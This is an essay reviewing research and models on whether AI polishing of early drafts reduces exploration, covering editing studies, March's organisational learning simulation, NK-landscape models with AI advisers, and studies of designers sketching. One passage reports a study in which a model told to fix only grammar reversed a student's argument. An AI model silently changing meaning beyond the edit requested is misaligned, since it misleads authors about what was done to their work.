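# Does AI Polishing of Early Drafts Cut Off Human Exploration and Discovery?

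## What polishing an early draft means and how it could narrow a search

Polishing a draft means making it look or read as more finished by correcting, rewording or restructuring it, or by filling in its gaps. Writers have mostly done this near the end of a piece of work. AI assistants built on language models (systems that generate and edit text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) can do it within seconds at any stage, including the early draft, when the author is still working out what the idea is. The question is whether polishing this early makes people consider fewer alternatives and miss discoveries they would otherwise have made.

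In an invented but ordinary case, a sleep researcher types half a page of notes after a day with her data. She writes that night-shift nurses who nap seem to do worse on a memory test, but mostly in the Tuesday group. She wonders whether coffee is the cause, whether the nurses who nap were already exhausted, and what "worse" means here. She asks an AI assistant for a clean version. It returns a clear, sensible page with a title, three headings and the thesis that napping on night shifts impairs memory, probably through grogginess after waking. Coffee is now listed under "Limitations".

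People often ask AI for help with early drafts. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT concern text the user has supplied, though that figure includes critique and translation as well as editing. Five of the six academic writers interviewed for *LogicTree* (2026) started from fragments such as rough outlines, and all six used language models to look for a structure in their fragments or to expand partial content.

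### Four things an assistant may do to a note

Correcting the language means fixing spelling, grammar and punctuation, such as adding the missing apostrophe in "its the coffee". Rewording puts a claim into other words: "seem to do worse" might become "perform worse". Restructuring changes order and grouping, and here it moved the thesis to the top and the coffee to the bottom. Filling gaps adds content the author did not supply, such as the grogginess in this example.

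Restructuring a draft and filling its gaps can settle questions that the author had left open. The sleep researcher's note lists three rival explanations without ranking them. To give the page a thesis, the assistant had to put one first, and it chose without any evidence about which one is right. It also moved coffee, one of the possible explanations, to "Limitations", as if it were only a factor to control for. The sentence about grogginess goes further by explaining why naps would hurt memory. The researcher had given no reason because she did not know whether they did.

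Correcting and rewording are safer, but they can also change a claim. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, gives the example of "roughly 1.5 percent water" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent", a one-word edit that changes the claim. Kaliutau planted changes of this size in 80 passages and asked four language models to judge whether the meaning had stayed the same. The judges wrongly approved the planted change 23 to 60 percentage points more often, depending on the judge, when a model had also rewritten the surrounding prose. An author rereading her own claim might do better than these automatic judges.

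An assistant asked to perform one operation may also perform others. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise student essays on self-driving cars, in one condition with an instruction to fix only the grammar. One student had argued that the perks of the cars do not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America is not ready. The "grammar" edit reversed the claim, saying that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and dropped the "perhaps". A study of AI "editing" may therefore have manipulated all four operations at once.

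In every case, polishing changes the level of finish, meaning how complete and precise a drawing, prototype or text looks, whatever the quality of the idea in it. Design research has long favoured rough prototypes for early work because they let designers try many ideas and keep attention off details. *Rethinking the UI of GenUI* (2026) points out that this research assumed that finish takes a lot of work, which generative AI has made untrue. The sleep researcher used to need a morning to write a clean page, and in that time she would probably have had to say what she meant by "worse".

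### Exploring, settling and counting ideas

Exploration is effort spent on new alternatives whose value is uncertain, while exploitation is effort spent on improving or using an alternative already chosen. The distinction comes from organisation theory. March's *Exploration and exploitation* (1991) classed search, experimentation and play as exploration, and refinement, efficiency and execution as exploitation. March worried that adaptive processes refine exploitation faster than exploration, which helps in the short run but does damage in the long run. Polishing looks like exploitation almost by definition, since it improves what is already on the page.

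A lateral transformation is a single step to a related but different idea, such as the sleep researcher's move from naps to coffee. A vertical transformation is a single step to a more detailed version of the same idea, such as her move from naps to naps longer than an hour.

Fixation means sticking to the features of an example or a first idea, often without noticing. In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) distinguish cognitive fixation, in which a person's own knowledge and habits keep them from thinking of some ideas, from design fixation, in which people converge on the surface features of examples they have seen. A polished version of a person's own note fits neither category neatly, because it presents their own idea in a form that looks like an example.

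Researchers have to score ideas to find out whether any of this reduces discovery. *Metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness* (Shah, Vargas-Hernandez and Smith, 2003) proposed four measures that much of design research has adopted. Two of them, quantity and variety, describe a whole session, and the other two, novelty and quality, describe each idea. Variety is the number of different kinds of idea from one person or team. Originality, which is close to their novelty, is how unusual an idea is compared with the other ideas people offer for the same task. Pool diversity is a separate measure of how much different people's ideas differ from one another.

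Variety can rise while pool diversity falls, or the reverse. Suppose three people each propose four ways to cut food waste in a canteen, once on their own and once with the same AI assistant.

| Person | Unaided | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | two ideas on portion size, two on price | one each on portion size, signs, donation, forecasting |
| Ben | two on storage, two on forecasting | one each on portion size, signs, donation, forecasting |
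| Carla | two on donation, two on compost | one each on portion size, signs, donation, forecasting |

Each person's variety doubles, from two kinds of idea to four, so scoring Ana, Ben and Carla separately would make the assistant look successful. But the group drops from six kinds to four, and price, storage and compost have disappeared. Pool diversity can be measured by pairing every idea with every idea from somebody else and counting the pairs that join different kinds. All 48 pairs do so without the assistant, and 36 do with it.

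All such counts depend on what the researchers treat as one kind. If they group portion size and price together as "serving policy", Ana's unaided variety falls from two to one. *Axiom-based aggregation functions for calculating variety, novelty, quality and quantity* criticizes the field for having no clear method for deciding when two ideas differ and no established way to compute a novelty score for a whole set.

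### How polishing could cost discoveries

People who return to their own rough notes or drawings can reinterpret them, which means reading a different meaning in them. This tends to happen where a passage is vague or fits badly. A student interviewed for *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) described the general experience: "Writing itself is how I clarify my argument".

*Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* (Wang, 2026) describes a case in which the assistant makes no mistake. An author has written that a proposed mechanism explains why an outcome recurs, but her evidence shows only that it recurs. She tries to repair the sentence herself, goes back to a group of reports headed "persistence through change," and finds that she cannot say what persists. In some reports the outcome returns after a change of procedure, while in others the process continues and the outcome changes. With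 more work she might reach the idea that the process adjusts and that the adjustment sometimes fails, which would be an explanation she did not have when she started. Instead she asks a model for a revision, which keeps the claim that the outcome recurs and drops the mechanism. The new sentence is correct, and she understands why. But it also removes her reason for going back to the reports, so they stay under their old heading.

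Wang constructed this case, so it cannot show how often such losses occur. But I think it convincingly shows that checking the output would not reveal them, because the author would be looking for errors and there are none. Wang grants that a good teacher could have supplied the same sentence, but a teacher is not available at every difficulty.

A polished draft could also lead its author to premature commitment, which means settling on one idea before considering other worthwhile ones. The economist Johan Fourie opens a 2026 working paper, *Writing Is Not Thinking*, with a historian who has a familiar explanation, an unfamiliar rival, and one document that only the rival explains. She asks a model for a draft before stating the problem herself, and the model will usually return the familiar explanation. From then on she compares revisions with a finished text.

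Fourie describes two mechanisms. The draft becomes a reference point, so later versions gain credit for resembling it. It also becomes the default, because the historian now has a plausible manuscript instead of a blank page if she does nothing. Fourie concedes that nobody has tested either mechanism on scholars, and adds that a good free draft ought to shorten the search somewhat, so stopping earlier is not in itself a mistake. The historian asked for a whole draft, so her case is at the gap-filling end of polishing. For milder polishing, the worry is closer to one the University of Iowa (2026) raises in its guidance, that a smoother draft can start to feel like evidence that the idea is sound.

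Other people might have brought back the discarded explanation, but polish may discourage them too. Atlassian's *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems* reports an experiment in which reviewers were less willing to criticize a proposal after AI had polished it.

When many authors polish their drafts with AI, the risk is that their ideas become more alike. De Freitas and colleagues argue that separate sessions with a model draw on the same training distribution, so an industry can explore a narrower range of solutions even as each person in it becomes more productive. Abdulhai and colleagues provide more direct evidence about polishing. In the essays they studied, human revisions changed the meaning a little, in various directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and in a common direction. Those were complete essays on a single topic, and the results might differ for early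 notes. Losing variety would matter most where nobody yet knows the right framing, as in AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

### How it could help

Polishing frees time that an author can use to explore. Fourie imagines an author with forty hours to work on her argument. If each serious reformulation takes seven hours to write and one to check against the evidence, she can examine five. If a model cuts the writing to one hour, she can examine twenty. This holds only if she spends the saved hours on new versions, the versions really differ, and she still checks each one. Outputs from one model tend to resemble one another, so the gain in exploration may be less than fourfold.

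People can also polish too early without AI. In *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation* (2025), long bouts of minor edits at the start of writing coincided with breakdowns in generating ideas. An assistant that handled these edits might free up such writers' attention, though the study does not show that the edits caused the breakdowns.

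Clear writing can expose gaps in the author's thinking. The sleep researcher may read "napping impairs memory" and realise that she doesn't believe it. This works only if the assistant leaves the gap visible instead of filling it. Asking for criticism avoids the problem because the author then makes the repair. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a large undergraduate course. Students who received AI-mediated feedback on first drafts improved them more than other students did, although being in that group brought no additional gain on a later test. This result supports using AI as a critic of early drafts.

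The case for polishing is strongest for people who find writing difficult. Fourie describes a researcher with good data who needs three hours to write a page of English that a native speaker could write in one. Correcting and rewording her draft saves most of that extra time without changing her argument. It may also make the pool of ideas more diverse by including ideas that would otherwise never reach readers.

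### What a decisive experiment would compare

The experiment would compare polished early drafts with rough ones and follow both to the final result. Several hundred researchers could each write rough notes on two open questions in their field. An AI would polish one of each researcher's two notes, chosen by coin toss, and leave the other exactly as typed. Each researcher would then spend the same number of hours on both questions, so that any time saved by polishing could go into exploration. Separate groups would each receive one kind of polishing (correction, rewording, restructuring or gap-filling), because an average over all four could hide a harm from one of them.

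De Freitas and colleagues warn that fluent output inflates the scores of ideas regardless of their quality, so the experimenters would put all the final results into one common style before experts judged them blind. The experts would rate quality and originality, and the experimenters would measure the variety within each author's results and the diversity of the whole pool for each question. The experimenters would also need to look at the best results separately from the average, because one exceptional idea can be worth more than dozens of ordinary ones, and polishing might raise the average while removing the exceptional ideas.

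Final texts alone would not show why the groups differed. Wang suggests tracing one difficulty through the drafts and exchanges with the model to see whether the author ever returns to it. In the sleep researcher's case, that means checking whether coffee ever reappeared as an explanation. Fourie would compare authors who receive a generated draft first with authors who get help only after their own attempt, and later test both without the tool. If the draft-first authors did just as well and did not cluster around the draft's framing, the supposed harms would be small.

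Existing experiments address this only indirectly, because they study abstracts, which summarise findings that somebody already has. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors edited AI-generated abstracts less than human-written ones on average, though authors with doctorates did the reverse. Lighter editing might mean that authors deferred to the text, or just that they found fewer faults to fix. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that linguistic differences between the two kinds of abstract remained after human editing.

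## Models of when to keep exploring and when to settle

March's 1991 paper on exploration and exploitation includes a computer simulation of an organisation whose members learn from one another. In the simulation, organisations that reach agreement quickly end up knowing less than those that take longer. The simulation does not model drafting, but it shows how something that helps each person immediately can leave the group worse off later. The worry about early polishing has the same structure.

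### Why fast agreement lowers knowledge

March models reality as 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Fifty people in an organisation each hold a belief about every fact, which can be 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means no opinion. Their starting beliefs are random, so on average they know nothing. The organisation also has a "code", the official beliefs in its procedures, norms and rules, which starts at 0 for every fact.

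In each round, people first learn from the code. Where the code holds an opinion that differs from a person's own, the person adopts the code's opinion with a fixed probability, called the socialisation rate. The code also learns from people, but only from those who are right about more facts than it is. The larger the majority of this group that disagrees with the code on a fact, the more likely the code is to change its opinion on that fact. For example, if the code's learning rate is 0.5 and those who disagree outnumber the rest of the group by three, the code changes with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

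Nobody in the organisation observes reality directly. Knowledge improves only because the code is updated to match the beliefs of better-informed people, including their false ones, and everybody copies the code. Once all 50 people agree with the code on every fact, nothing more changes, even if some of the shared beliefs are wrong.

Across 80 runs, slower socialisation led to more knowledge at the end, especially when the code itself learned quickly. The code is more accurate than the average member, so each person gains by adopting its beliefs promptly. But the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. If someone who is right about an unpopular fact adopts the code's belief in the first few rounds, the organisation may lose that fact before the code learns it.

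March then mixed fast learners, who adopted the code's opinion 90% of the time, with slow learners, who did so 10% of the time. These organisations ended up knowing more than uniform ones with the same average learning rate. Along the way, most of the gains came from the slow learners but went to the fast ones, so nobody had a selfish reason to learn slowly. Bringing in newcomers with random beliefs also helped when socialisation was fast, even though they knew less than the people they replaced.

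An AI assistant could have a similar effect to a higher socialisation rate if it moved many people's notes towards the same account of a problem. The models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested did push essays in a common direction, although changing an essay does not necessarily change its author's beliefs.

March's second model is about competition to come first, which can also occur in research. When many organisations compete, one whose results vary widely has a better chance of winning than a steadier one with the same average, and this variation matters more as the number of competitors grows. March expected information technology to make many decisions more reliable, which would lower the risk of finishing last but might also lower the chance of finishing first.

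### Ten hours to find one good idea

Suppose someone has ten hours to find an idea and write it up. A rough version of an idea takes one hour. Polishing the chosen idea by hand takes four hours and adds nothing to its value. Each idea's value is independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. She can tell from the rough versions which idea is best.

If n ideas have random values between 0 and 100, they divide that range into n+1 gaps of equal average length. The best idea lies one gap below 100, so its expected value is 100n/(n+1).

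| Way of working | Ideas | Expected best | Chance that the best exceeds 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing by hand | 6 | 85.7 | 26% |
| Free polishing, all ten hours spent on ideas | 10 | 90.9 | 40% |
| Free polishing, stopping at two ideas | 2 | 66.7 | 10% |

With free polishing, she breaks even at six ideas. Because each new idea adds less than the one before it, going on to ten raises her result by only 5.2 points, while stopping at two lowers it by 19. Free polishing lowers the average result if more than about one person in five stops at two ideas and the rest use all ten hours.

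The comparison doesn't count what someone who stops after two hours could do with the other eight. A person with another good problem to work on might do better overall by stopping.

March describes a standard assumption in theories of limited rationality that could explain why someone would stop so soon, which is that people search less once their best option is above their target. Suppose she accepts the first draft that looks worth at least 70. If drafts look as good as they are, she needs 3.3 ideas on average and ends up with a draft worth 85 on average (ignoring the ten-hour limit, which she would rarely reach). Now suppose polishing makes every draft look 20 points better. She then accepts anything truly worth 50 or more, stops after two ideas on average, and ends up with a draft worth 75 on average. On this account, the harm comes from mistaking polish for quality. Someone who knew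 about the 20 points could raise her target to 90 and get the same results as without polishing.

### When rough ideas are hard to judge, or lead to others

The example assumes that she can judge a rough idea, which is often false. A proposed mechanism may sound fine until somebody tries to write down what it predicts. If she can't judge an idea until she has polished it, she has to choose blindly among six rough ones, for an expected value of 50. Working by hand, she would do better to write and polish two ideas at five hours each, for an expected best of 66.7. If polishing takes none of her time, the expected best rises to 90.9 when she uses all her hours, and it is still 66.7 if she stops after two ideas.

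*Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) offers some support from ideas that language models generated. Re-ranking raw ideas produced no strong, non-duplicate ones, which appeared only after a model had refined the candidates. Refining 40 candidates picked at random produced slightly more of them than refining all 50, at lower cost. Using a quick check to find promising rough ideas produced fewer strong ideas, at higher cost, than the best selection method. So the rough versions may have carried little information about which ideas would turn out well. But refinement can also change an idea, or make it look better to whoever scores it, and these results do not separate those effects from better judgement.

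Developing an idea helps the sleep researcher judge it only if the work tests the idea. Her polished page made the idea look well developed, but it contained no new evidence about which explanation was right.

The example also assumes that ideas arrive independently, but rereading one idea often leads to another. Suppose each rough note leads to one further idea, taking no extra time, and a polished page leads to none. Six hours of rough work then yield twelve ideas with an expected best of 92.3, slightly more than the 90.9 from ten polished ones. The two approaches would tie if the six notes led to four extra ideas. This calculation favors rough notes, since related ideas are probably similar in value as well as in content.

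She could do better by writing ten rough notes, letting each prompt another idea, and polishing only the best idea. That gives twenty ideas and an expected best of 95.2. Free polishing is useful here because it comes last.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (Battu, 2026) models this question of timing. A person works for two equal periods, one with full AI guidance and one with none. "Breadth" is the share of possible approaches the person has come up with unaided, and it grows only in the unaided period. "Compression" is how strongly the person's thinking pulls back to the approach the AI supplied. It builds up during the assisted period, faster when breadth is low, and then fades.

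The order of the aided and unaided periods doesn't affect final breadth, but it may affect how much compression remains. Early help creates more compression because the person has few alternatives yet, but that compression has a whole unaided period to fade, while compression from late help has no time to fade. Early help therefore leaves the person more stuck only if alternatives form faster than compression fades. For example, if an unaided period supplies three quarters of the missing approaches and cuts compression by half, early help leaves twice as much compression as late help. If the period instead supplies half of the missing approaches and cuts compression by three quarters, late help leaves twice as much.

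This is pure theory, and much of the result depends on Battu's assumption that help narrows thinking more when a person has few ideas of their own. This seems testable in people. Battu proposes giving some participants a suggested explanation at the start and others the same suggestion after they have worked alone for a while, then having both groups solve related problems unaided. The theory would fail if the groups explored equally widely. Battu exempts assistants that present competing hypotheses, and emergencies, where the aim is to settle quickly on a reliable procedure.

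### Problems whose parts depend on one another

In March's model, each belief is right or wrong regardless of the others. Choices in research usually interact, and an NK landscape is a simple way to represent this. It is an artificial problem with N yes-or-no choices, where the payoff from each choice depends on that choice and K others. A solution's score is the average of these payoffs.

If K is 0, a solver can settle each choice separately. If K is larger, a change that helps one solution can ruin another. Suppose a drug development team has to choose an animal for testing and a method for predicting which molecules will work. Its current choices score 60. Changing only the animal gives 40 and changing only the method gives 30, but changing both gives 90. A team that tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 60. Its solution is a local peak, meaning that no single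 change improves it although a better solution exists elsewhere. With 20 choices of two options each, there are about a million possible solutions, too many for the team to try all of them.

A polished page may be a local peak in this sense. Its title, definitions and section order all fit the thesis, so changing only the thesis makes the page worse until the rest is changed to match. The sleep researcher could make coffee the main explanation in the original note without making anything else in it wrong.

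In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman used NK landscapes to study how quickly a group should share its solutions. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) describes how they compared a network in which everyone could see everyone else's solution with one in which members could see only their immediate neighbours' solutions. Members copied the best solution they could see. The group with slower communication did better in the long run. Copying more often also brought quick gains but a worse final result, because members explored less and the group got stuck on a local peak.

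### Simulated researchers who consult an AI

In *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (Proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society, 2025), O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues added an AI to this kind of simulation. Their 100 simulated researchers work on a problem with N = 20 and K = 5. In each round, a researcher can copy a better solution from a neighbour, query the AI, or flip one randomly chosen setting. Researchers keep a change only if it raises their score, but a query that doesn't help still uses up the round.

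The AI can advise on only four of the 20 choices. It was tested in two roles. The "Oracle" represents AI that digests the literature, and it replaces some of the copying from neighbours. The "Quant" represents AI that analyses data, and it replaces some of the independent exploration. The standard Oracle passes on the four settings used by one of the ten best researchers, picked at random, while the standard Quant passes on those used by the best researcher. Each role also has a personalised version, which instead tries all 16 combinations of the four settings and recommends the one that best suits the researcher asking.

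The paper reports 1,000 runs of each set-up and compares communities with the standard AI, the personalised AI, no AI, and the personalised AI for only half the members. Its measure of diversity, the average share of settings on which two researchers differ, is a form of pool diversity.

Diversity fell faster with the standard AI than without any AI. Communities using the standard Oracle did well early and then converged on a mediocre solution. Communities using the standard Quant did worst regardless of the other settings. In later rounds, the best researcher's four choices often clashed with the other 16 choices of the person asking, who then rejected the advice and wasted a round.

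The effect of personalised AI depended on how often researchers queried it and how rugged the problem was. At a query rate of 0.25, the community using it did best in both AI roles, though it only slightly beat the half-and-half community when the AI was a Quant. At a rate of 0.75, the personalised Quant community led early but settled too soon and ended up behind the community without AI. O'Brien and colleagues report that the half-and-half community did best at this higher rate, probably because members without AI kept exploring and the others could copy what they found. This resembles March's mixture of fast and slow learners. On a much more rugged problem, with K = 10, frequent queries to the personalised AI helped.

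*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026), a later simulation by three of the same authors, divided the 20 choices into ten that the AI can advise on and ten that it cannot, and varied how strongly the two halves depend on each other. Uniform advice reduced diversity by 25% on average, but it still helped when the halves were nearly independent, researchers used the AI in moderation, and they could explore only a few choices by themselves. In those cases the community had converged on something good. When the halves were closely linked, uniform advice helped little at best and did harm when researchers relied on it heavily.

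Personalised advice helped more reliably here than in the earlier paper. The AI now suggested the single best change for each researcher, and diversity held steady or rose slightly at lower rates of use. The benefit grew when researchers focused their own exploration on the choices the AI could not handle. But this AI had complete information about each researcher's situation and the exact payoff of every change it considered. The paper warns that real systems have to infer both, and that its results are not a general endorsement of personalisation.

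These simulated AIs supply parts of solutions, so they are closer to an assistant that fills gaps than to one that corrects grammar. But how much the parts of a problem depend on one another probably matters for polishing too. It may be one reason why correcting a draft is safer than restructuring it, since the argument depends on the order of the sections but hardly at all on spelling.

### Experiments with people

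Experiments with people have given conflicting results on whether slow communication helps. In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Mason and Watts report 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people solved a complex problem and shared information through different networks. Groups whose networks spread information quickly did better than groups with slower networks, even though the problem had features that theorists expected to favour slow networks. As Barkoczi and Galesic note, people in the faster networks also explored more, which one would not expect from Lazer and Friedman's simulation.

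*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports the opposite result from 16 data science competitions, in which groups with inefficient networks consistently found better solutions to difficult statistical problems. Participants adopted only better solutions, much like Lazer and Friedman's simulated agents.

The disagreement may come from how people choose which solution to copy. Barkoczi and Galesic simulated groups of 100 on NK landscapes and found that slow networks performed better when members copied the best performer they had looked at, while fast networks performed better when members copied the most common solution. Mason and Watts's participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their neighbours shared, so they may have been using something like the most-common-solution rule.

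On complex problems in these simulations, copying the most common solution worked best when agents looked at only three others, and less well when they looked at nine. Agents who see a small sample often miss the most common solution, so they keep exploring. An assistant trained on a very large body of text might reduce exploration if it gives everybody the familiar explanation. This is speculative, because the simulated agents checked every copied solution against its true score before adopting it.

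*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) gives another explanation. In its simulations, agents with different skills see different possible next steps. An agent can copy a neighbour's solution or collaborate by asking which steps the neighbour would see from the agent's own position. Slow networks did better when agents only copied, while fast networks did better when agents only collaborated.

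On complex problems, copying also made the group's best solution worse than if everyone had worked alone, although it raised the average. Akçakır and colleagues suggest that well-connected groups should collaborate first and copy later. Asking an AI assistant what a rough note might be missing is more like collaborating, and accepting its finished version is more like copying, so their suggestion fits the case for leaving polishing until the end.

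### What the simulations leave open

In the NK simulations, the simulated researchers learn the exact score of a solution as soon as they try it, so they never mistake bad advice for good. Fazelpour and colleagues point out that real researchers may be unable to judge a suggestion in the areas where they most want help, and expect bad advice to do more harm in practice than in their model. On the other hand, the simulated researchers keep querying the AI at the same rate after it has stopped being useful, whereas real people might notice and change their habits.

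These models imply that early polishing would do harm if people stopped looking sooner because a draft seemed good enough, or if they lost ideas that the rough version would have prompted. For a whole field, the danger is greatest when everyone relies heavily on the same advice about closely linked choices. Simulations cannot establish whether people behave this way with real drafts or whether published science has become less varied. Those questions require evidence from people's actual drafting and from publication records.

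## Studies of designers sketching

Since the 1970s, researchers have recorded designers working on early drafts, mostly pencil sketches. The recordings show in detail what people do with an unfinished drawing. One experiment is more relevant to polishing because designers also had to use a program that drew only exact shapes.

### Drawing, looking and drawing again

Donald Schön (1992), who studied how professionals work, described designing as a conversation between a designer and the materials of a situation. The designer looks at the situation, makes a move such as drawing a line, and looks again at the result. It often includes something unplanned, which Schön called "back-talk", and the designer's next move responds to it. An architect might draw a corridor to join two rooms, notice that it encloses a courtyard, and make the courtyard the centre of the house.

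Schön and Wiggins argue in *Kinds of Seeing and Their Functions in Designing* (1992) that when designers look at a page, they construct the meaning of what is there as well as registering it. Schön told an interviewer, in Bennett's *Reflective Conversation with Materials* (1996), that there is no direct path from a designer's intention to the outcome. If he was right, an AI assistant that turns a note straight into a finished page skips the work during which the intention would have changed.

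In *The Backtalk of Self-Generated Sketches*, Goldschmidt (2003) writes that "one reads off the sketch more information than was invested in its making". Her main example is a drawing by nine-year-old Naomi, who was shown a photograph of a man on a bench with his arm around one woman while a second woman leaned on his shoulder. Naomi drew what she thought the second woman was imagining, that the man had chosen her instead. The woman's dress came out too wide, so Naomi decided she was pregnant, which fitted the story because the woman saw herself as his wife. A neater drawing would not have given Naomi that idea. Goldschmidt concedes that Naomi may have thought of it only when the experimenter asked about the dress.

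Goldschmidt also describes research on children under three, who will explain what part of a scribble shows if they have just made it. They give a different explanation or none when shown their own older scribbles or somebody else's. If adults are at all similar, an author may find less in a page that an assistant has rewritten than in her own note. But material from elsewhere can also help, as in a study by Casakin and Goldschmidt, where architects produced designs that were rated more creative when they had ready-made pictures to look at.

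People's own drawings can also limit them. Naomi drew standing figures, probably because they are easier to draw, although the people in the photograph are sitting. The computer scientist Seymour Papert cut an opening in his kitchen wall to get a view through a window across the hallway, but saw less than he had hoped. He used a floor plan to explain the problem to a designer. The designer sketched a section, a vertical slice through the building, which Papert had not thought of drawing. It made it obvious that the heights of the counter and the windowsill limited the view. An assistant could help in the same way by putting a note into a different form, and the new version could be as rough as the old one.

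### Nine designers with a pencil and with MacDraw

These examples do not show whether roughness itself matters. Goel (1992), in *"Ill-Structured Representations" for Ill-Structured Problems*, tested this by changing the tools designers could use. Goel began by comparing a sketch with a diagram of a chess position. In the diagram, anyone can tell whether a piece is a rook or a queen, and a rook always means the same thing. A sketch differs in its ambiguity and density.

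Ambiguity means that the same marks can stand for different things. In one session, a graphic designer drew a human head and later reinterpreted it as a light bulb. Density means that there could always be another mark between any two. If a system allows only lines that are a whole number of feet long, nothing lies between one foot and two. If it allows fractions, there are lines of 1.25 feet, 1.125 feet and endlessly many others. Ideas can also be dense, with each one shading into the next.

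Goel expected both properties to encourage lateral transformations, which are moves from one idea to a related but different one. Ambiguity would let a designer read a drawing in a new way, and density would let her move from one drawing to a slightly different one. In an earlier study, he had found many lateral transformations in the preliminary phase of design, when designers sketched and committed to little. Vertical transformations, which add detail to the same idea, were common later, when designers switched to more exact drawings. But designers might have chosen the kind of drawing that suited each phase.

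Goel gave nine expert industrial and graphic designers two one-hour sessions. In one, they could use any tools they liked, and all chose paper and pencil. In the other, they used MacDraw, an early drawing program, with the freehand tool switched off and the grid switched on, so they could make only precise lines, boxes and circles. All nine used more sophisticated drawing software in their jobs. The tasks included designing a poster for a Shakespeare festival, a desk clock to commemorate Earth Day and a toy for a 15-month-old.

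| Average per session | Pencil and paper | MacDraw | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretations of earlier drawings | 2.4 | 0.67 | yes |
| Lateral transformations between drawings | 8.9 | 3.2 | yes |
| Lateral transformations between ideas | 8.0 | 3.9 | yes |
| Drawings that varied an earlier drawing | 11.2 | 3.0 | yes |
| Ideas that varied an earlier idea | 10.4 | 4.1 | yes |
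| Episodes, each about one drawing | 16.4 | 14.4 | no |
| New solutions, judged by the drawing | 5.2 | 4.0 | no |
| New solutions, judged by the idea | 5.6 | 3.9 | no |

The designers made nearly as many drawings with MacDraw as with a pencil, but fewer lateral transformations. There was about one for every two pencil drawings and about one for every four or five MacDraw drawings. Goel also observed informally that when designers had a new idea on paper, they quickly followed it with several variations, whereas in MacDraw they spent most of their effort detailing and refining the idea.

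Goel argues that the difference was not just due to MacDraw being harder to use. He grants that designers forced to draw with a twelve-foot pencil would also explore less, but says a clumsy tool should have affected everything. Sessions were about the same length with both tools (57.7 minutes with a pencil and 53.2 with MacDraw), as were episodes (2.5 and 2.8 minutes), and the number of new solutions did not differ significantly.

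This answer is only partly convincing. With nine designers, a test can easily miss a real difference, and the number of new solutions, judged by the idea, fell by 30%. A tool can also be clumsy at only some tasks. Making a head slightly rounder takes a second with a pencil and is awkward with a grid and perfect circles, while starting a new drawing might be equally easy with both. That may be close to what Goel means by a lack of density, but it makes the result depend on how much effort small changes took, and an AI assistant makes small changes very easy.

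Goel takes another objection more seriously. His counts came partly from what designers said as they worked, and people leave a fuller record when the tool suits the way they think. If designers think in rough, shifting images, MacDraw may have kept lateral transformations out of the record without preventing them. Goel replies that this objection requires a strong assumption about how the mind represents things, one that contradicts much of the literature. But he also writes that the designers using MacDraw seemed to do all the work in their heads and record it afterwards. If they did, his counts may have missed some lateral transformations.

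Goel's conclusion also depends on the assumption that more lateral transformations are good for a design. He calls this assumption unproblematic but did not test it, and his paper reports no ratings of the posters, clocks and toys. His closest measure of variety is the count of new solutions, and MacDraw's effect on that count was uncertain. Designers using MacDraw did clearly produce fewer variations on ideas they already had.

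### Discoveries in a drawing

Masaki Suwa and Barbara Tversky studied when designers notice something unplanned. They filmed novice and experienced architects designing a museum, then had each architect watch the film and comment on every pen stroke. *External Representations Contribute to the Dynamic Construction of Ideas* (Suwa and Tversky, 2002) reports that new ideas were likely to come immediately after an architect noticed an unintended feature or relation in the sketch. A new idea, in turn, made further discoveries of this kind more likely.

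*The Roles of Sketches in Early Conceptual Design Processes* (Suwa, Gero and Purcell, 1998) analyses one of the architects in detail. The architect, who had practised for more than 20 years, filled seven sheets of tracing paper in 45 minutes. About ten minutes in, he had just drawn a rectangle for an 80,000-square-foot car park when he noticed that the museum needed half that area. He cut the rectangle in half to get the building, which happened to come out long and narrow.

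On the first two sheets, this architect mostly drew and looked, and thought relatively little about what the spaces were for. Thoughts about function became more frequent on the third sheet and dominated the next few. If writers work similarly, an assistant that polishes a first draft would step in before the author has done much interpreting. However, detailed drawing did not stop the architect from changing his mind. On the seventh sheet, which he had set aside for a building plan, he replaced the spatial arrangement he had relied on since the third.

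It is hard to tell from these recordings whether the discoveries caused the ideas. An architect who is working well for a few minutes may both notice more and think of more. The architects also explained their strokes afterward, when it is easy to give a tidier reason than the one they had at the time. The film helped them remember the sequence, but they could still have given tidier reasons.

In a later experiment, reported in *Constructive Perception*, Suwa and Tversky (2003) studied reinterpretation separately from drawing. They gave 48 people four minutes with each of four ambiguous drawings to write down as many interpretations as they could. Across the four drawings, professional designers averaged 48.6 interpretations, design students 49.2, and cognitive science students 29.0. In an earlier study by the same researchers, professionals had outperformed both design students and office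 workers, but their advantage over design students did not reappear in this experiment.

Two of the drawings had rigid lines and two had sketchy lines, and people found about the same number of interpretations in each of the four. So neat lines did not stop people from seeing new things in a drawing that was still ambiguous. This fits Goel's theory that reinterpretation depends on ambiguity and density, not on neatness itself. It also suggests that polishing would do little harm to reinterpretation if it changed only the look of a draft. But the participants were interpreting other people's drawings and had been told to look for new meanings, which an author may never do with her own draft once it looks finished.

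People who were better at spotting several simple shapes hidden in a complex figure tended to find more interpretations, as did people who were better at thinking of a word linking two unrelated words. Both correlations were modest (0.25 and 0.36), and skill at mentally rotating objects had almost no correlation with the number of interpretations.

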